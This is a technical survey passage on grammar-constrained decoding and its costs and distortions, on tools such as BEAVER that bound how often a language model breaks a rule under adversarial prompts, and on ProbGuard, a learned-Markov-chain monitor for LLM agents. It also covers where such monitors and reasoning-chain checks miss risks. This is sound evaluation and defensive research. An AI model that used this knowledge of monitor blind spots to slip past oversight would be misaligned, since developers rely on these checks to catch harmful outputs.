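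Sometimes the grammar allows only one continuation. After `{"ap` in the clinic example, the software can insert the rest of "approved" without running the model, which saves time. But the same text can usually be split into tokens in several ways, and *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) notes that the chosen split changes the model's later probabilities.

The guarantee covers only outputs that the model completes. Developers usually limit the number of tokens, and if generation hits the limit in the middle of a record, the result is only the beginning of a valid output. A grammar that allows text fields of any length lets the model continue forever. A developer can treat a cut-off output as a failure and try again, or write a grammar whose longest output fits within the limit.

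### What the mask costs in time

A vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, and checking each one at every step would be slow. XGrammar, a widely used engine for constrained decoding, does most of these checks before generation starts. It can do this because, as *XGrammar-2* (2026) explains, most tokens are always legal or always illegal in a given state of the grammar. XGrammar stores these results and checks only the few remaining tokens at run time. This works less well when an application sends a new grammar with each request, because the engine has to process each grammar first.

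*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the remaining slowdown on vLLM, a popular program for running language models. When the software handled eight or more requests at once, requiring JSON reduced speed by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, while the experimenters had predicted a factor of at least two. With eight requests, Qwen3-8B dropped from 1,155 to 908 tokens per second and Llama-3.1-8B from 1,121 to 1,063.

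In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), however, constrained decoding made small models 3.6 to 8.2 times slower than a plain prompt on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On a second set of maths problems, none of the methods was slower than the plain prompt. The slowdown therefore probably depends on the software and output length as well as the mask.

Complicated grammars take longer to enforce. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that existing engines took much longer to compute masks for programming languages than for JSON. Its own method was up to 700 times faster on the programming languages. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, shrink the set of tokens that the engine has to search. They report that generation with the hardest grammars then takes about 1.2 to 2 times as long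 as unconstrained generation.

### How masking distorts the output

The mask removes illegal tokens, but it doesn't account for how likely the model is to continue legally after each legal one. Suppose a model starts with "a" with probability 0.9 and with "b" with probability 0.1. After "a", only 1% of its continuations are legal, while after "b" all of them are. Without a mask, it would produce a legal output starting with "a" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and one starting with "b" with probability 0.1. Among its legal outputs, the share that start with "a" is therefore

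0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) ≈ 8%.

With the mask, 90% of outputs start with "a", because the grammar allows both first tokens and the mask does not change their probabilities. Once the software has drawn "a", the mask allows only continuations to which the model gave very low probability.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this effect with a real model, Mixtral, in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1, the share of outputs ending in 1 fell to 30%. About half the time, the software drew 0 as the first digit, which left 00000 as the only legal output.

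To match the model's own distribution over legal outputs, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would continue legally after it. In the example, these chances are 0.01 for "a" and 1 for "b". Masking in effect rounds every chance above zero up to 1. The exact chance is intractable to compute in general because it depends on every possible continuation.

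### Correcting the distribution

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, which generates whole outputs without a mask and discards the illegal ones. The outputs it keeps have exactly the right distribution. In the example, 10.9% of outputs are legal, so it needs about nine attempts on average per legal output. If only one output in a million were legal, it would need an average of a million attempts.

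Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, keeps the mask and uses earlier outputs to adjust the token probabilities. It estimates each legal token's chance of leading to a legal output, starting at 1. After each output, it adds up the probability of the illegal tokens found along the way and lowers its estimates accordingly. Suppose every output in the example has only two tokens. After a single output starting with "a", 99% of the second token's probability turns out to be illegal. ASAp lowers the estimate for "a" to 0.01, and the next output has only an 8% chance of starting with "a". With longer outputs, each sample reveals only the illegal tokens along its own path, so the estimates improve slowly.

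Park and colleagues prove that ASAp eventually reaches the right distribution, but on some problems it was barely closer after 2,000 samples. On a programming problem where ASAp converged quickly, 1,588 of its 2,000 outputs were correct, compared with 12 for plain masking. On another where it converged slowly, 69 were correct, compared with 363 for masking.

Özgü and colleagues learn the correction in advance. For each grammar, they generate 1,000 outputs without a mask and record which are legal. They then train a small model, SHIM, that uses the parser's state, the lexer's state and the next token to predict the chance of a legal output. Training takes at most five minutes. SHIM changes only the probabilities of tokens that the mask already permits, so a bad prediction can distort the distribution but can't produce an invalid output.

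The table gives averages over 14 grammars for short logical formulas. Distance from the target is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a method matches the model's own distribution over legal outputs.

| Method | Distance from target | Seconds per output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking only | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, up to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
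| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

With only 100 samples, ASAp was further from the target than plain masking on 11 of the 14 grammars. The logistic regression was faster than masking, probably because it steers the model away from long forced endings. The results were less clear on database queries, where plain masking came closest to the target for one of the four. With the full query grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output, while SHIM took three to four seconds.

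*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) improves on rejection sampling by avoiding beginnings that have already failed. In a small test by Özgü and colleagues, it still discarded 44% to 62% of its attempts. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead moves the extra computation into training, rewarding the model for good outputs while the mask is on. This teaches the model to work with the mask but also changes its original distribution.

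The distortion may not affect a program that needs one valid record, but a developer who wants varied test inputs needs the right distribution. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) found that test inputs generated with masking exercised fewer parts of the program under test.

### Whether constraints harm reasoning

Several studies have found that models solve fewer problems when their output has to follow a strict format. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical explanation. A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation per token. If the grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer after a single step. The paper proves that such a model can't always determine whether a network of one-way streets contains a route from one given point to another. This limit disappears if the model can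 write out intermediate steps first. The proof of the limit relies on a widely believed conjecture about the difficulty of such problems, and it covers only grammars with a finite number of possible outputs.

The paper's remedy, also called CRANE, lets the model reason freely and turns the mask on only between two markers, such as << and >>. The prompt instructs the model to put its final answer between them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on maths word problems whose answers are formulas.

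| Model | No reasoning, no mask | Mask throughout | Reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

CRANE did best for all nine models in the experiment. The first two columns are nearly equal, so the mask itself did little harm. Models masked throughout did worse than those that reasoned freely because the grammar did not allow reasoning.

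CRANE weakens the guarantee, because nothing forces the model to write the opening marker. Depending on the model, 88% to 100% of its answers were valid formulas, compared with 91% to 99% when the mask was applied throughout. The 600-token limit may explain some of the invalid answers with either method. Reasoning also made CRANE's outputs about 5 to 16 times as long as those with the mask throughout.

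Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking can't lower accuracy if the prompt, the reasoning and the required format stay the same. Let p be the probability that the unmasked model gives the correct answer, and let Zₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. If the correct answer is legal, its probability with the mask is

p / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T),

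which is at least p because no Zₜ is greater than 1.

This is consistent with the finding that masking distorts the output, because the two results use different baselines. Suppose that in the earlier example every output starting with "b" is correct and no other output is. The model is right 10% of the time with or without a mask, so masking doesn't reduce accuracy. Among the unmasked model's legal outputs, however, 92% are correct. A developer who can discard illegal outputs and try again would therefore get a correct answer far more often than one who uses the mask.

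In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had models reason freely about a word puzzle, then had a second model extract the answer. Masking this second step raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points for all six models. The researchers conclude that the harm reported in earlier studies came mostly from comparing different prompts and formats. The CRANE results fit this explanation.

Small models may still do poorly with strict formats. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, producing the format can use a substantial part of their capacity. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) has the model write an unconstrained draft, then produce the constrained output with the draft in its context. For a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, this raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 15% to 39%.

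### From syntax to types

A program can follow a language's grammar and still fail to compile. Mündler and colleagues found that only 6% of the compilation errors in TypeScript programs written by language models were syntax errors. The other 94% were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that takes text.

In one example, a model has written "parseInt(num", where num is a number and parseInt requires text. The grammar allows the model to close the bracket here, but the program would then fail to compile. Adding ".toString()" first would prevent the error by converting the number to text. An ordinary type checker can't be used during generation because it rejects every unfinished program. The software has to determine whether the unfinished expression can still become text, so it searches the operations available on numbers, then those available on the results of those operations,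 and so on.

This search could continue forever, so the software skips very complicated types. It may therefore block some valid programs, but it never permits a badly typed one, as the guarantee requires. Type constraints cut compilation errors by more than half and raised the number of working programs by 3.5% to 5.5% when models wrote or translated code. That number rose by 37% when models repaired code that didn't compile. The guarantee covers only the part of TypeScript that the tool supports and only programs that the model finishes, which may be why some errors remained.

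Stronger invariants soon become undecidable. If a developer wants every generated program to finish running, the mask may permit the stop token only when the program written so far would finish, and by Rice's theorem no software can decide this for every program. As with types, the tool has to block some programs that would finish to be sure of blocking all those that wouldn't. Undecidability can also arise when the output isn't a program. If a text has to satisfy two grammars at once, no algorithm can decide for every pair of grammars whether such a text exists.

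Other checks are decidable but too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) checks only some of the tokens, so it can use almost any checking program. It is fastest when the model already tends to follow the rule. If the checker detects only existing violations, and not whether the text can still be completed validly, the model can still reach a point where every token is illegal.

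### Valid output can still be wrong or unsafe

A record that follows the grammar may still contain a false diagnosis or a dangerous dose. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes the guarantee as covering the decoding procedure, not whether a generated program does the right thing.

Adding limits on values to the grammar prevents some of these errors but can hide others. Suppose the clinic's grammar allows doses up to 1,000 mg, and a model that writes one digit per token is about to write 2500. After "250", the grammar forbids another zero, so the record gives a dose of 250 mg. That may be just as wrong for the patient, but it looks plausible. If the software had checked the finished output instead, it would have rejected 2,500 mg, and someone might have noticed the model's mistake.

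A grammar can also make a model's answer worse by excluding the right one. If a record needs a diagnosis and has no value for "unknown", the model has to name a disease even when the notes don't support any. If the grammar doesn't allow refusals, the model can't refuse a harmful request. Developers can add these options, but the mask can't make the model choose them when it should. A developer can at best bound how often the model breaks rules about meaning, such as "never give dangerous medical advice".

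## Bounding the probability that a language model breaks a rule

For many rules about meaning, a program such as a toxicity classifier or a scanner for insecure code can check a finished text. A developer who runs the model can apply this program to every response and withhold those that fail. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the check, so the developer needs to know before publishing how often the model breaks the rule by itself.

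Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, presented a tool that bounds this probability for a given prompt, and they replaced its experiments with new ones in 2026. The quantity they bound is

P = Σ μ(r), summed over every response r that passes the check,

where μ(r) is the probability that the model produces r, or the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Nobody can compute this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10^165 possible texts of 32 tokens. BEAVER instead computes a lower and an upper bound on P. Both are sound as long as the checking program is deterministic, so that it always gives the same verdict on the same text.

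### A tree of partial responses

BEAVER builds a tree whose root is the empty response. Each branch adds one token, and a node's probability is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it. Expanding a leaf into its children takes one run of the model. A path ends at the stop token or at a length limit.

At any point, each leaf is in one of three groups. Satisfying leaves are complete responses that have passed the check, and violating leaves have failed it. All other leaves are unresolved. The probabilities of all the leaves add up to 1, which gives the bounds

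lower bound = satisfying,
upper bound = satisfying + unresolved = 1 − violating.

The lower bound assumes that every unresolved leaf will lead to a violation, and the upper bound assumes that none will.

Suppose the checker has passed responses with a total probability of 0.55 and rejected responses totaling 0.25, leaving 0.20 unresolved. The probability P that a response follows the rule is then between 0.55 and 0.75. If the developer requires at least 90% of responses to follow the rule, the prompt fails even if every unresolved response follows it. Suresh and colleagues call such a prompt risky. A prompt is safe if the lower bound meets the requirement, and undecided if the requirement lies between the two bounds.

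In the paper's toy example, a model has to give a command for listing files. The checker rejects any response containing "rm", which deletes files, or either of two other forbidden terms. At first, the model gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15, "rm" 0.12 and three other options 0.13 in total. BEAVER expands "ls" and finds that the response stops there with probability 0.18 and continues with "-la" with probability 0.36. After eight model evaluations, it has found satisfying responses with a total probability of 0.58 and a violating one with probability 0.09. The probability that the model follows the rule is thus between 0.58 and 0.91, and the prompt is undecided.

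In this example, the checker could have rejected "rm" immediately, because no later text can remove it. Checking partial responses would have saved three of the eight evaluations and lowered the upper bound to 0.83, so the prompt would have counted as risky. This shortcut is sound only for rules where no continuation can undo a violation. An earlier version, *Beaver*, accepted only rules of this kind, while the later version can also wait and check complete responses.

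### Why the likeliest leaf comes first

BEAVER always expands the unresolved leaf with the highest probability. It stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it has used its budget of model evaluations.

Suresh and colleagues prove that no other order reaches the tolerance with fewer evaluations. The proof relies on the fact that adding a token never makes a partial response more probable. If the tolerance is 0.001 and a method has not expanded a partial response with probability 0.002, then either that response or an earlier part of it is still an unresolved leaf with probability at least 0.002, so the method has not reached the tolerance. Every method must therefore expand every partial response with probability above 0.001. BEAVER expands leaves in descending order of probability, so it expands exactly those responses and then stops.

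The same reasoning limits the number of evaluations. Fewer than 1,000 partial responses of any given length can have a probability above 0.001, so a 32-token limit means fewer than 32,000 evaluations.

The order is optimal for reaching the tolerance, but not necessarily for deciding whether a prompt is risky or safe. A leaf with probability 0.3 may lead to thousands of endings, while one with probability 0.2 may end at the next token and settle whether the prompt is risky. In one experiment on insecure code, a rule that favoured branches where violations had already been found decided 178 of 300 prompts, against 157 for BEAVER's rule, but used 30% more evaluations.

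Keeping every token at every step would take too much time and memory, so BEAVER keeps only the 500 most likely tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 99% of the probability. It counts the probability of the discarded tokens as unresolved, so the bounds stay sound but widen slightly, by about 0.02 on average for the two harder tasks below.

### Results for five models

Suresh and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks:

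- **Privacy:** a response must not contain any of 3,294 email addresses from a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron.
- **Insecure code:** when the model continues a C or C++ program, the result must not match any of 64 patterns for insecure code.
- **Toxicity:** the classifier Detoxify must not give any part of the response, read from its beginning, a toxicity score of 0.5 or more.

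Each task had 300 prompts. Every prompt combined a request with instructions that pressured the model to break the rule, so the results describe models under attack rather than in ordinary use. The length limit was 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks. With a requirement of 0.9, a prompt is risky if more than 10% of the model's responses are certain to break the rule.

| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: undecided | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: undecided |
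| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

A model that does well on one rule may do badly on another. Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts for toxicity, but for insecure code it had nearly as many as Gemma-3-12B. For privacy, each of the five models had 145 to 162 risky prompts.

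With 32 prompts running at once, verifying each prompt took about two minutes for insecure code or toxicity and 3.5 seconds for privacy. A whole set of 300 therefore took less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or two for the largest model. For toxicity, running Detoxify rather than the language model took nearly three-quarters of the time.

### Compared with sampling

The team compared BEAVER with a sampling method that is also sound. The sampler draws complete responses, checks each one and adds its exact probability to either the total for responses that satisfy the rule or the total for those that break it, counting repeated responses only once. Both methods had the same maximum number of model evaluations.

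On toxicity, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the sampler, which used 4.4 times as many evaluations. On insecure code, BEAVER found 1.2 times as many risky prompts, and the sampler used 1.5 times as many evaluations. On privacy, the two methods classified the prompts almost identically, but the sampler needed 13 times as many evaluations because it repeatedly drew the same few addresses.

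The large difference on toxicity comes partly from BEAVER's checking of partial responses. Suppose a response has a 30% chance of becoming toxic at its third token. BEAVER can add that 0.3 to the violating total at once. The sampler has to finish each response, and a single 32-token response may have a probability of only one in a million, so the sampler would have to draw a huge number of different endings to account for the same 0.3.

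However, this sampler is much weaker than ordinary statistical testing because it doesn't use the frequency of violations in its sample. If at most 10% of responses to a prompt broke the rule, ten independent responses would include five or more violations less than 0.2% of the time. Generating ten responses takes at most 320 evaluations, while BEAVER used an average of 595 per prompt for Gemma-3-12B on toxicity. On average, at least 68% of that model's responses to these prompts were toxic, so checking for five or more violations in ten responses would probably identify most of its risky prompts.

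Testing can also provide evidence that a model is safe. If 44 responses in a row follow the rule, the developer can be 99% confident that the violation rate is below 10%. This takes at most 1,408 evaluations, well below the 2,500 that BEAVER was allowed for each prompt. Testing needs many evaluations only when the true rate is close to 10%.

BEAVER's main advantage over testing is therefore that its verdicts have no sampling error, not that it needs less computation. Sampling error matters more when there are many verdicts. If a developer tests 1,500 prompts at 99% confidence each, up to 15 verdicts could be wrong on average. The developer could reduce that number by raising the confidence level, which would take somewhat more responses.

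### Why so many prompts stay undecided

Across the five models, BEAVER left 46% of the insecure-code prompts and 21% of the toxicity prompts undecided. A larger budget would not have settled most of the 694 undecided insecure-code prompts, because at most 126 of them had run out of evaluations. The rest had reached the tolerance of 0.001, but their many small unresolved leaves still added up to too much probability for a verdict.

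A lower tolerance helps, but each tenfold reduction takes five to seven times as many evaluations. The table shows this for Qwen3-4B on insecure code, in a run with a much larger budget.

| Tolerance | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Evaluations per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100 | 24 | 176 | 219 |
| 0.001 | 104 | 53 | 143 | 1,161 |
| 0.0001 | 108 | 93 | 99 | 6,126 |

Most of the newly decided prompts were safe. To prove that a prompt is risky, BEAVER needs violating branches with a total probability of just over 0.1, and it can often reject a branch early, whereas a proof of safety requires complete satisfying responses that total at least 0.9. A model can phrase a refusal in thousands of ways, and if each has a probability below the tolerance, BEAVER can't count any of them as satisfying.

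The bounds also depend on how the software draws tokens. Temperature sharpens or flattens the model's token probabilities before each draw. The main experiments used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, but deployed systems often use a lower value and consider only the most likely tokens. When the team verified Qwen3-4B with a temperature of 0.7 and at most 20 tokens at each step, the number of undecided insecure-code prompts fell from 144 to 9, and the number of evaluations per prompt fell from 1,134 to 305.

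A developer who controls deployment should therefore verify the settings the system will use, because bounds for one setting do not apply to another. For example, always choosing the most likely token reduced the number of risky toxicity prompts from 52 to 31. But when the weights are public, users can choose any settings.

### From single prompts to a distribution

Each BEAVER verdict applies to one exact prompt, so changing a word requires a new run. To cover many prompts, Suresh and colleagues draw a random sample from a defined set, run BEAVER on each sampled prompt, and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of the set that BEAVER would classify as risky. The sets in the experiments contained 4,096 to 10,000 combinations of a request and adversarial instructions. Each verdict is sound, but the guarantee for the whole set is statistical because it relies on a sample.

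With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts in the full set are risky for each model. For insecure code, the lower bound is at least 27% for every model and 46% for Llama-3.3-70B. For toxicity, the lower bound is at least 83% for three of the models, but only 14% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

These intervals count undecided prompts as not risky, so the true share of risky prompts could be above their upper ends. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, the interval runs from 29% to 40%, but the true share could be much higher because 143 of the 300 prompts were undecided. An upper limit has to come from the prompts that BEAVER proved safe. There were 54 of these, which implies that at least 13.8% of the full set is safe. The true share of risky prompts is therefore between 29% and 86%, with 95% confidence.

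These figures also depend on which adversarial instructions the team chose. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who finds a new method, because that attacker's instructions come from a different distribution.

### Whether answers follow their reasoning

Some models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers may read it to judge whether the model is behaving safely. Suresh and colleagues used BEAVER to test whether the answer follows from the chain. A chain is usually much too long for the tree, so they sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts and verified only the answer that followed each chain.

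On toxicity, the answers were mostly consistent with the reasoning. When a chain of reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, BEAVER classified the answer as risky in 6 of 103 cases for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 9 of 301 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. This doesn't prove the other answers were safe. For the Qwen3 model, BEAVER could certify only one of the 301 as safe, and most were undecided.

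On insecure code, the figures were 11 of 49 and 80 of 164 for chains whose draft code had passed the check. In the cases that the team inspected, the draft passed only because it stopped before the line that would have been insecure. These results show that someone reading the chain can miss a risk, but they are not good evidence that the models planned secure code and then wrote something else.

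A single chain may also be unrepresentative. For the DeepSeek model, nine of the ten insecure-code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others.

### Model checking the likeliest tokens

A tree of responses is also a Markov chain, in which each partial text is a state. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, used this fact to apply ordinary probabilistic model checking. Their tool, LLMCHECKER, takes a starting text and a number of tokens to generate, then builds the chain as follows:

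1. At each state, it takes the likeliest tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a limit k.
2. It adds a new state for each of these tokens, with the model's own probability.
3. It sends all the remaining probability to a placeholder state, where generation ends.
4. A separate program gives each text a score, for example for sentiment or gender bias.

The model checker Storm then evaluates PCTL queries about the scores. A query can cover the whole text, for example to find the probability that it stays readable at every step.

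For example, Gross and colleagues gave several models the words "The player won because" and let each generate five more tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. For Mistral-7B, the probability that the text leaned towards male terms at some point was 0.0365, compared with 0.0030 for female terms. The chain for the first query had about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check.

These results are exact for the restricted process, but they don't cover the unrestricted model, because the placeholder omits what would follow the less likely tokens. With α = 0.8, up to 20% of the probability can go to the placeholder at each step, or more if the limit of 15 tokens applies first. Even without that limit, as little as 0.8^5 ≈ 33% of the probability may remain after five steps. So 0.0365 is a sound lower bound for the full model, but the true probability could be as high as about 0.71.

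For the same reason, a result of zero does not show that the full model never produces biased text. Gross and colleagues describe the method as a partial verification of text generation. An analyst could get a sound upper bound by adding the placeholder's probability to the result, as BEAVER does with its unresolved leaves. With the settings above, that bound would often be too loose to be useful.

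The restricted results may still help compare models or prompts. After the opening words of a famous novel, for example, the probability of a close match to the original text was 0.33 for Gemma-7B and 0.06 for Gemma-2B. But such a difference could also arise because the two models lose different amounts of probability to the placeholder.

### One-sided bounds for rare violations

A model that breaks a rule once in a million responses would easily pass the 0.9 requirement, but it could still cause harm if millions of people use it. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for such rare violations. They build the same kind of tree, but add up the probabilities of only the violating branches. The total is a sound lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, because any violations the search misses would only add to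 it.

Nearly all the likely responses are harmless, so always expanding the most likely leaf would waste effort. Nazeri and colleagues guide the search with the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They average these separately over 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses and use the difference between the averages as a direction that indicates harm. The search favours partial responses that are probable and whose activations are close to this direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the bound is weaker but still sound.

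They tested this on dangerous requests that the models usually refused, with about 1,000 generated tokens for each setting. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no violations. For one request to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, the Clopper-Pearson interval from sampling ran from 0 to about 0.05. The search raised the lower end to about 4 × 10⁻⁷, so 10 million responses to this prompt with the same settings would include at least four violations on average.

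Many of the other bounds were far too small to matter, and the lowest nonzero one was about 4 × 10⁻³⁴. The softmax gives every possible text some chance, so a nonzero probability alone does little to support Nazeri and colleagues' argument that their examples show the models "cannot be certified for safety". The size of the bound matters, and the harmful responses that the search finds are also useful because developers can use them for further training.

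The method cannot show that a prompt is safe, because it gives no upper bound below 1 on the probability of a violation. A low value for the lower bound is not evidence of safety, because the search may have missed the most likely violations.

Suresh and colleagues built their own version of the method and ran it on two models, with 50 prompts per task. On insecure code, it identified 12 risky prompts for one model and 13 for the other, while BEAVER identified 19 and 18. On toxicity, it identified 6 and 20, while BEAVER identified 8 and 47. But they counted a prompt as risky if its violation rate was above 10%, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well the method detects the rare violations it was designed to find.

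For rare violations, developers can use importance sampling, which gives an estimate instead of a sound bound. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws responses from unsafe versions of the model, which produce violations more often, and corrects for the difference in probability. If a harmful response has probability 0.01 in the unsafe version and 0.00001 in the model under test, each occurrence counts as 0.001 of a violation. Nazeri and colleagues object that such estimates have no guarantee of accuracy. However, an estimate may be more useful for planning than a sound lower bound that is many orders of magnitude too low.

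### Probabilities, length and the checker

Like constrained decoding, BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, so it works only for open-weight models and for developers checking their own models. The software that ran the model returned slightly different probabilities each time, so two runs with the same settings gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 of 300 prompts. The bounds in these experiments are therefore sound for the probabilities the software returned, which may differ slightly from those in later use.

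Response length is a more serious limit. Suppose a model has two equally likely choices at every token. After ten tokens, there are 1,024 partial responses, each with a probability just below 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would stop there, and if no response had ended or broken the rule by then, its bounds would still be 0 and 1. Continuing to 32 tokens would require expanding over 4 billion partial responses. Real models are often more predictable, especially when they write code or complete an email address, but an ordinary answer may be hundreds of tokens long.

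The experiments treat a response that reaches the length limit as complete, so a verdict of safe covers only the first 32 tokens, and the model may still write something toxic after that. A verdict of risky also holds for longer responses if later text can't undo a violation. This is true by definition for the toxicity rule, but the team assumes it for insecure code. If a later line could stop a pattern from matching, BEAVER might have rejected some branches that would have passed, and its upper bound could be too low.

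Finally, the bounds describe the checking program's verdicts, which may be wrong. In the earlier example, the checker rejected responses with a total probability of 0.25. If 0.20 of that came from harmless responses, the correct bounds would be 0.75 and 0.95, and the prompt would be undecided instead of risky. Wrongly accepting harmful responses could make a dangerous prompt look safe. Nazeri and colleagues used lists of forbidden terms in most of their experiments, and such a list can't distinguish a warning that mentions a term from instructions for using what the term names.

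The results also depend on the checker's threshold. In an earlier test on 318 prompts, raising Detoxify's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. Suresh and colleagues point out that ordinary benchmarks have the same weakness because they rely on the same checkers. A developer who wanted to bound real harm, and not just the checker's classifications, would also have to measure how often the checker is wrong. They could do this by asking people to judge a random sample of responses, for example, but that part of the guarantee would be statistical.

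## A language-model agent watched by a learned Markov chain

BEAVER bounds the risk of a single response, but a language-model agent acts in a series of steps. The model picks an action, such as a web request or a robot's movement, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next one. Many of the invariants that matter for agents concern the whole series. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that is boiling water when its owner asks for help with the groceries. Turning on the stove and leaving the kitchen are each harmless, but the robot must not stay away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

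ProbGuard is a runtime monitor that learns a Markov chain from recorded runs of the agent and uses it to predict such violations. It doesn't need the language model's weights or token probabilities, so it works with any agent as long as software can observe the agent's situation.

### From yes/no questions to a Markov chain

The method has five steps:

1. An expert writes a few yes/no questions, called predicates. For the stove, these are whether it is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the robot has been away for ten minutes. Each possible combination of answers is a state.
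2. Software records runs of the agent and counts how often each state follows each other state.
3. It adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, then turns the counts into probabilities.
4. The model checker PRISM computes P_safe for each state, which is the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state from there.
5. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up P_safe for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold θ.

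In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and it turned the stove on next 31 of those times, a frequency of 16.8%. Adding 1 to each transition count barely changes this frequency, but it matters for rare states. Suppose the recordings contain only three steps from the state "stove on, robot away", and none led to a violation. The plain frequency of a violation is zero, but if three transitions are possible from that state, the adjusted probability is 1/(3 + 3), or about 17%. After 300 steps without a violation, it would be 1/303, or about 0.3%.

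To see how step 4 works, let each step last a minute. When the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on, it leaves with probability 0.1, finishes cooking and turns the stove off with probability 0.3, and otherwise stays. When it is away, it returns with probability 0.2, passes the ten-minute limit with probability 0.024, and otherwise stays away. If y is the risk of a violation from the kitchen and x is the risk while the robot is away, then

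y = 0.1·x + 0.6·y and x = 0.2·y + 0.776·x + 0.024,

so x ≈ 0.138 and y ≈ 0.034. P_safe is therefore 0.97 in the kitchen and drops to 0.86 when the robot leaves. With θ = 0.9, the monitor intervenes as soon as the robot walks out. With θ = 0.7, it never intervenes before a violation.

An intervention can stop the agent or re-prompt it. Re-prompting adds a warning to the model's instructions, but the model may not follow it. The warning identifies the rule, the current state and the transition that makes the state risky.

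ProbGuard calculates P_safe on the assumption that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the recorded runs, whereas the probabilistic shields described earlier assume that it will take the safest actions from then on. ProbGuard can therefore raise an alarm in a state from which a careful agent could easily recover, so it makes sense to try a warning before stopping the agent.

Calling PRISM at every decision took 430 milliseconds on average. Because the chain doesn't change during use, ProbGuard can compute every P_safe in advance and look it up when needed. Lookups took 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest chains, 28 for 16 states and less than 50 for 32. These times are negligible compared with the time a language model needs to choose an action. However, each extra predicate can double the number of states.

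### Stopping the agent or warning it

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks from SafeAgentBench, a safety benchmark. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. They recorded 30 runs per task to learn each Markov chain.

The last column of the table shows what the completion rate would be if someone reached the same unsafe rate by cancelling runs at random before they started. The paper does not make this comparison.

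| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Completed with random cancelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 42.6% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 31.2% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 7.6% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 3.8% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 20.6% |

Every version did better than random cancelling, so the learned chains contain information about risk. But stopping runs at the strictest threshold prevented the agent from completing more than four-fifths of the tasks it would otherwise have finished. Without a monitor, the percentages of unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%, which suggests that no run counts as both. If so, about 87% of runs at this threshold ended with neither a violation nor a finished task.

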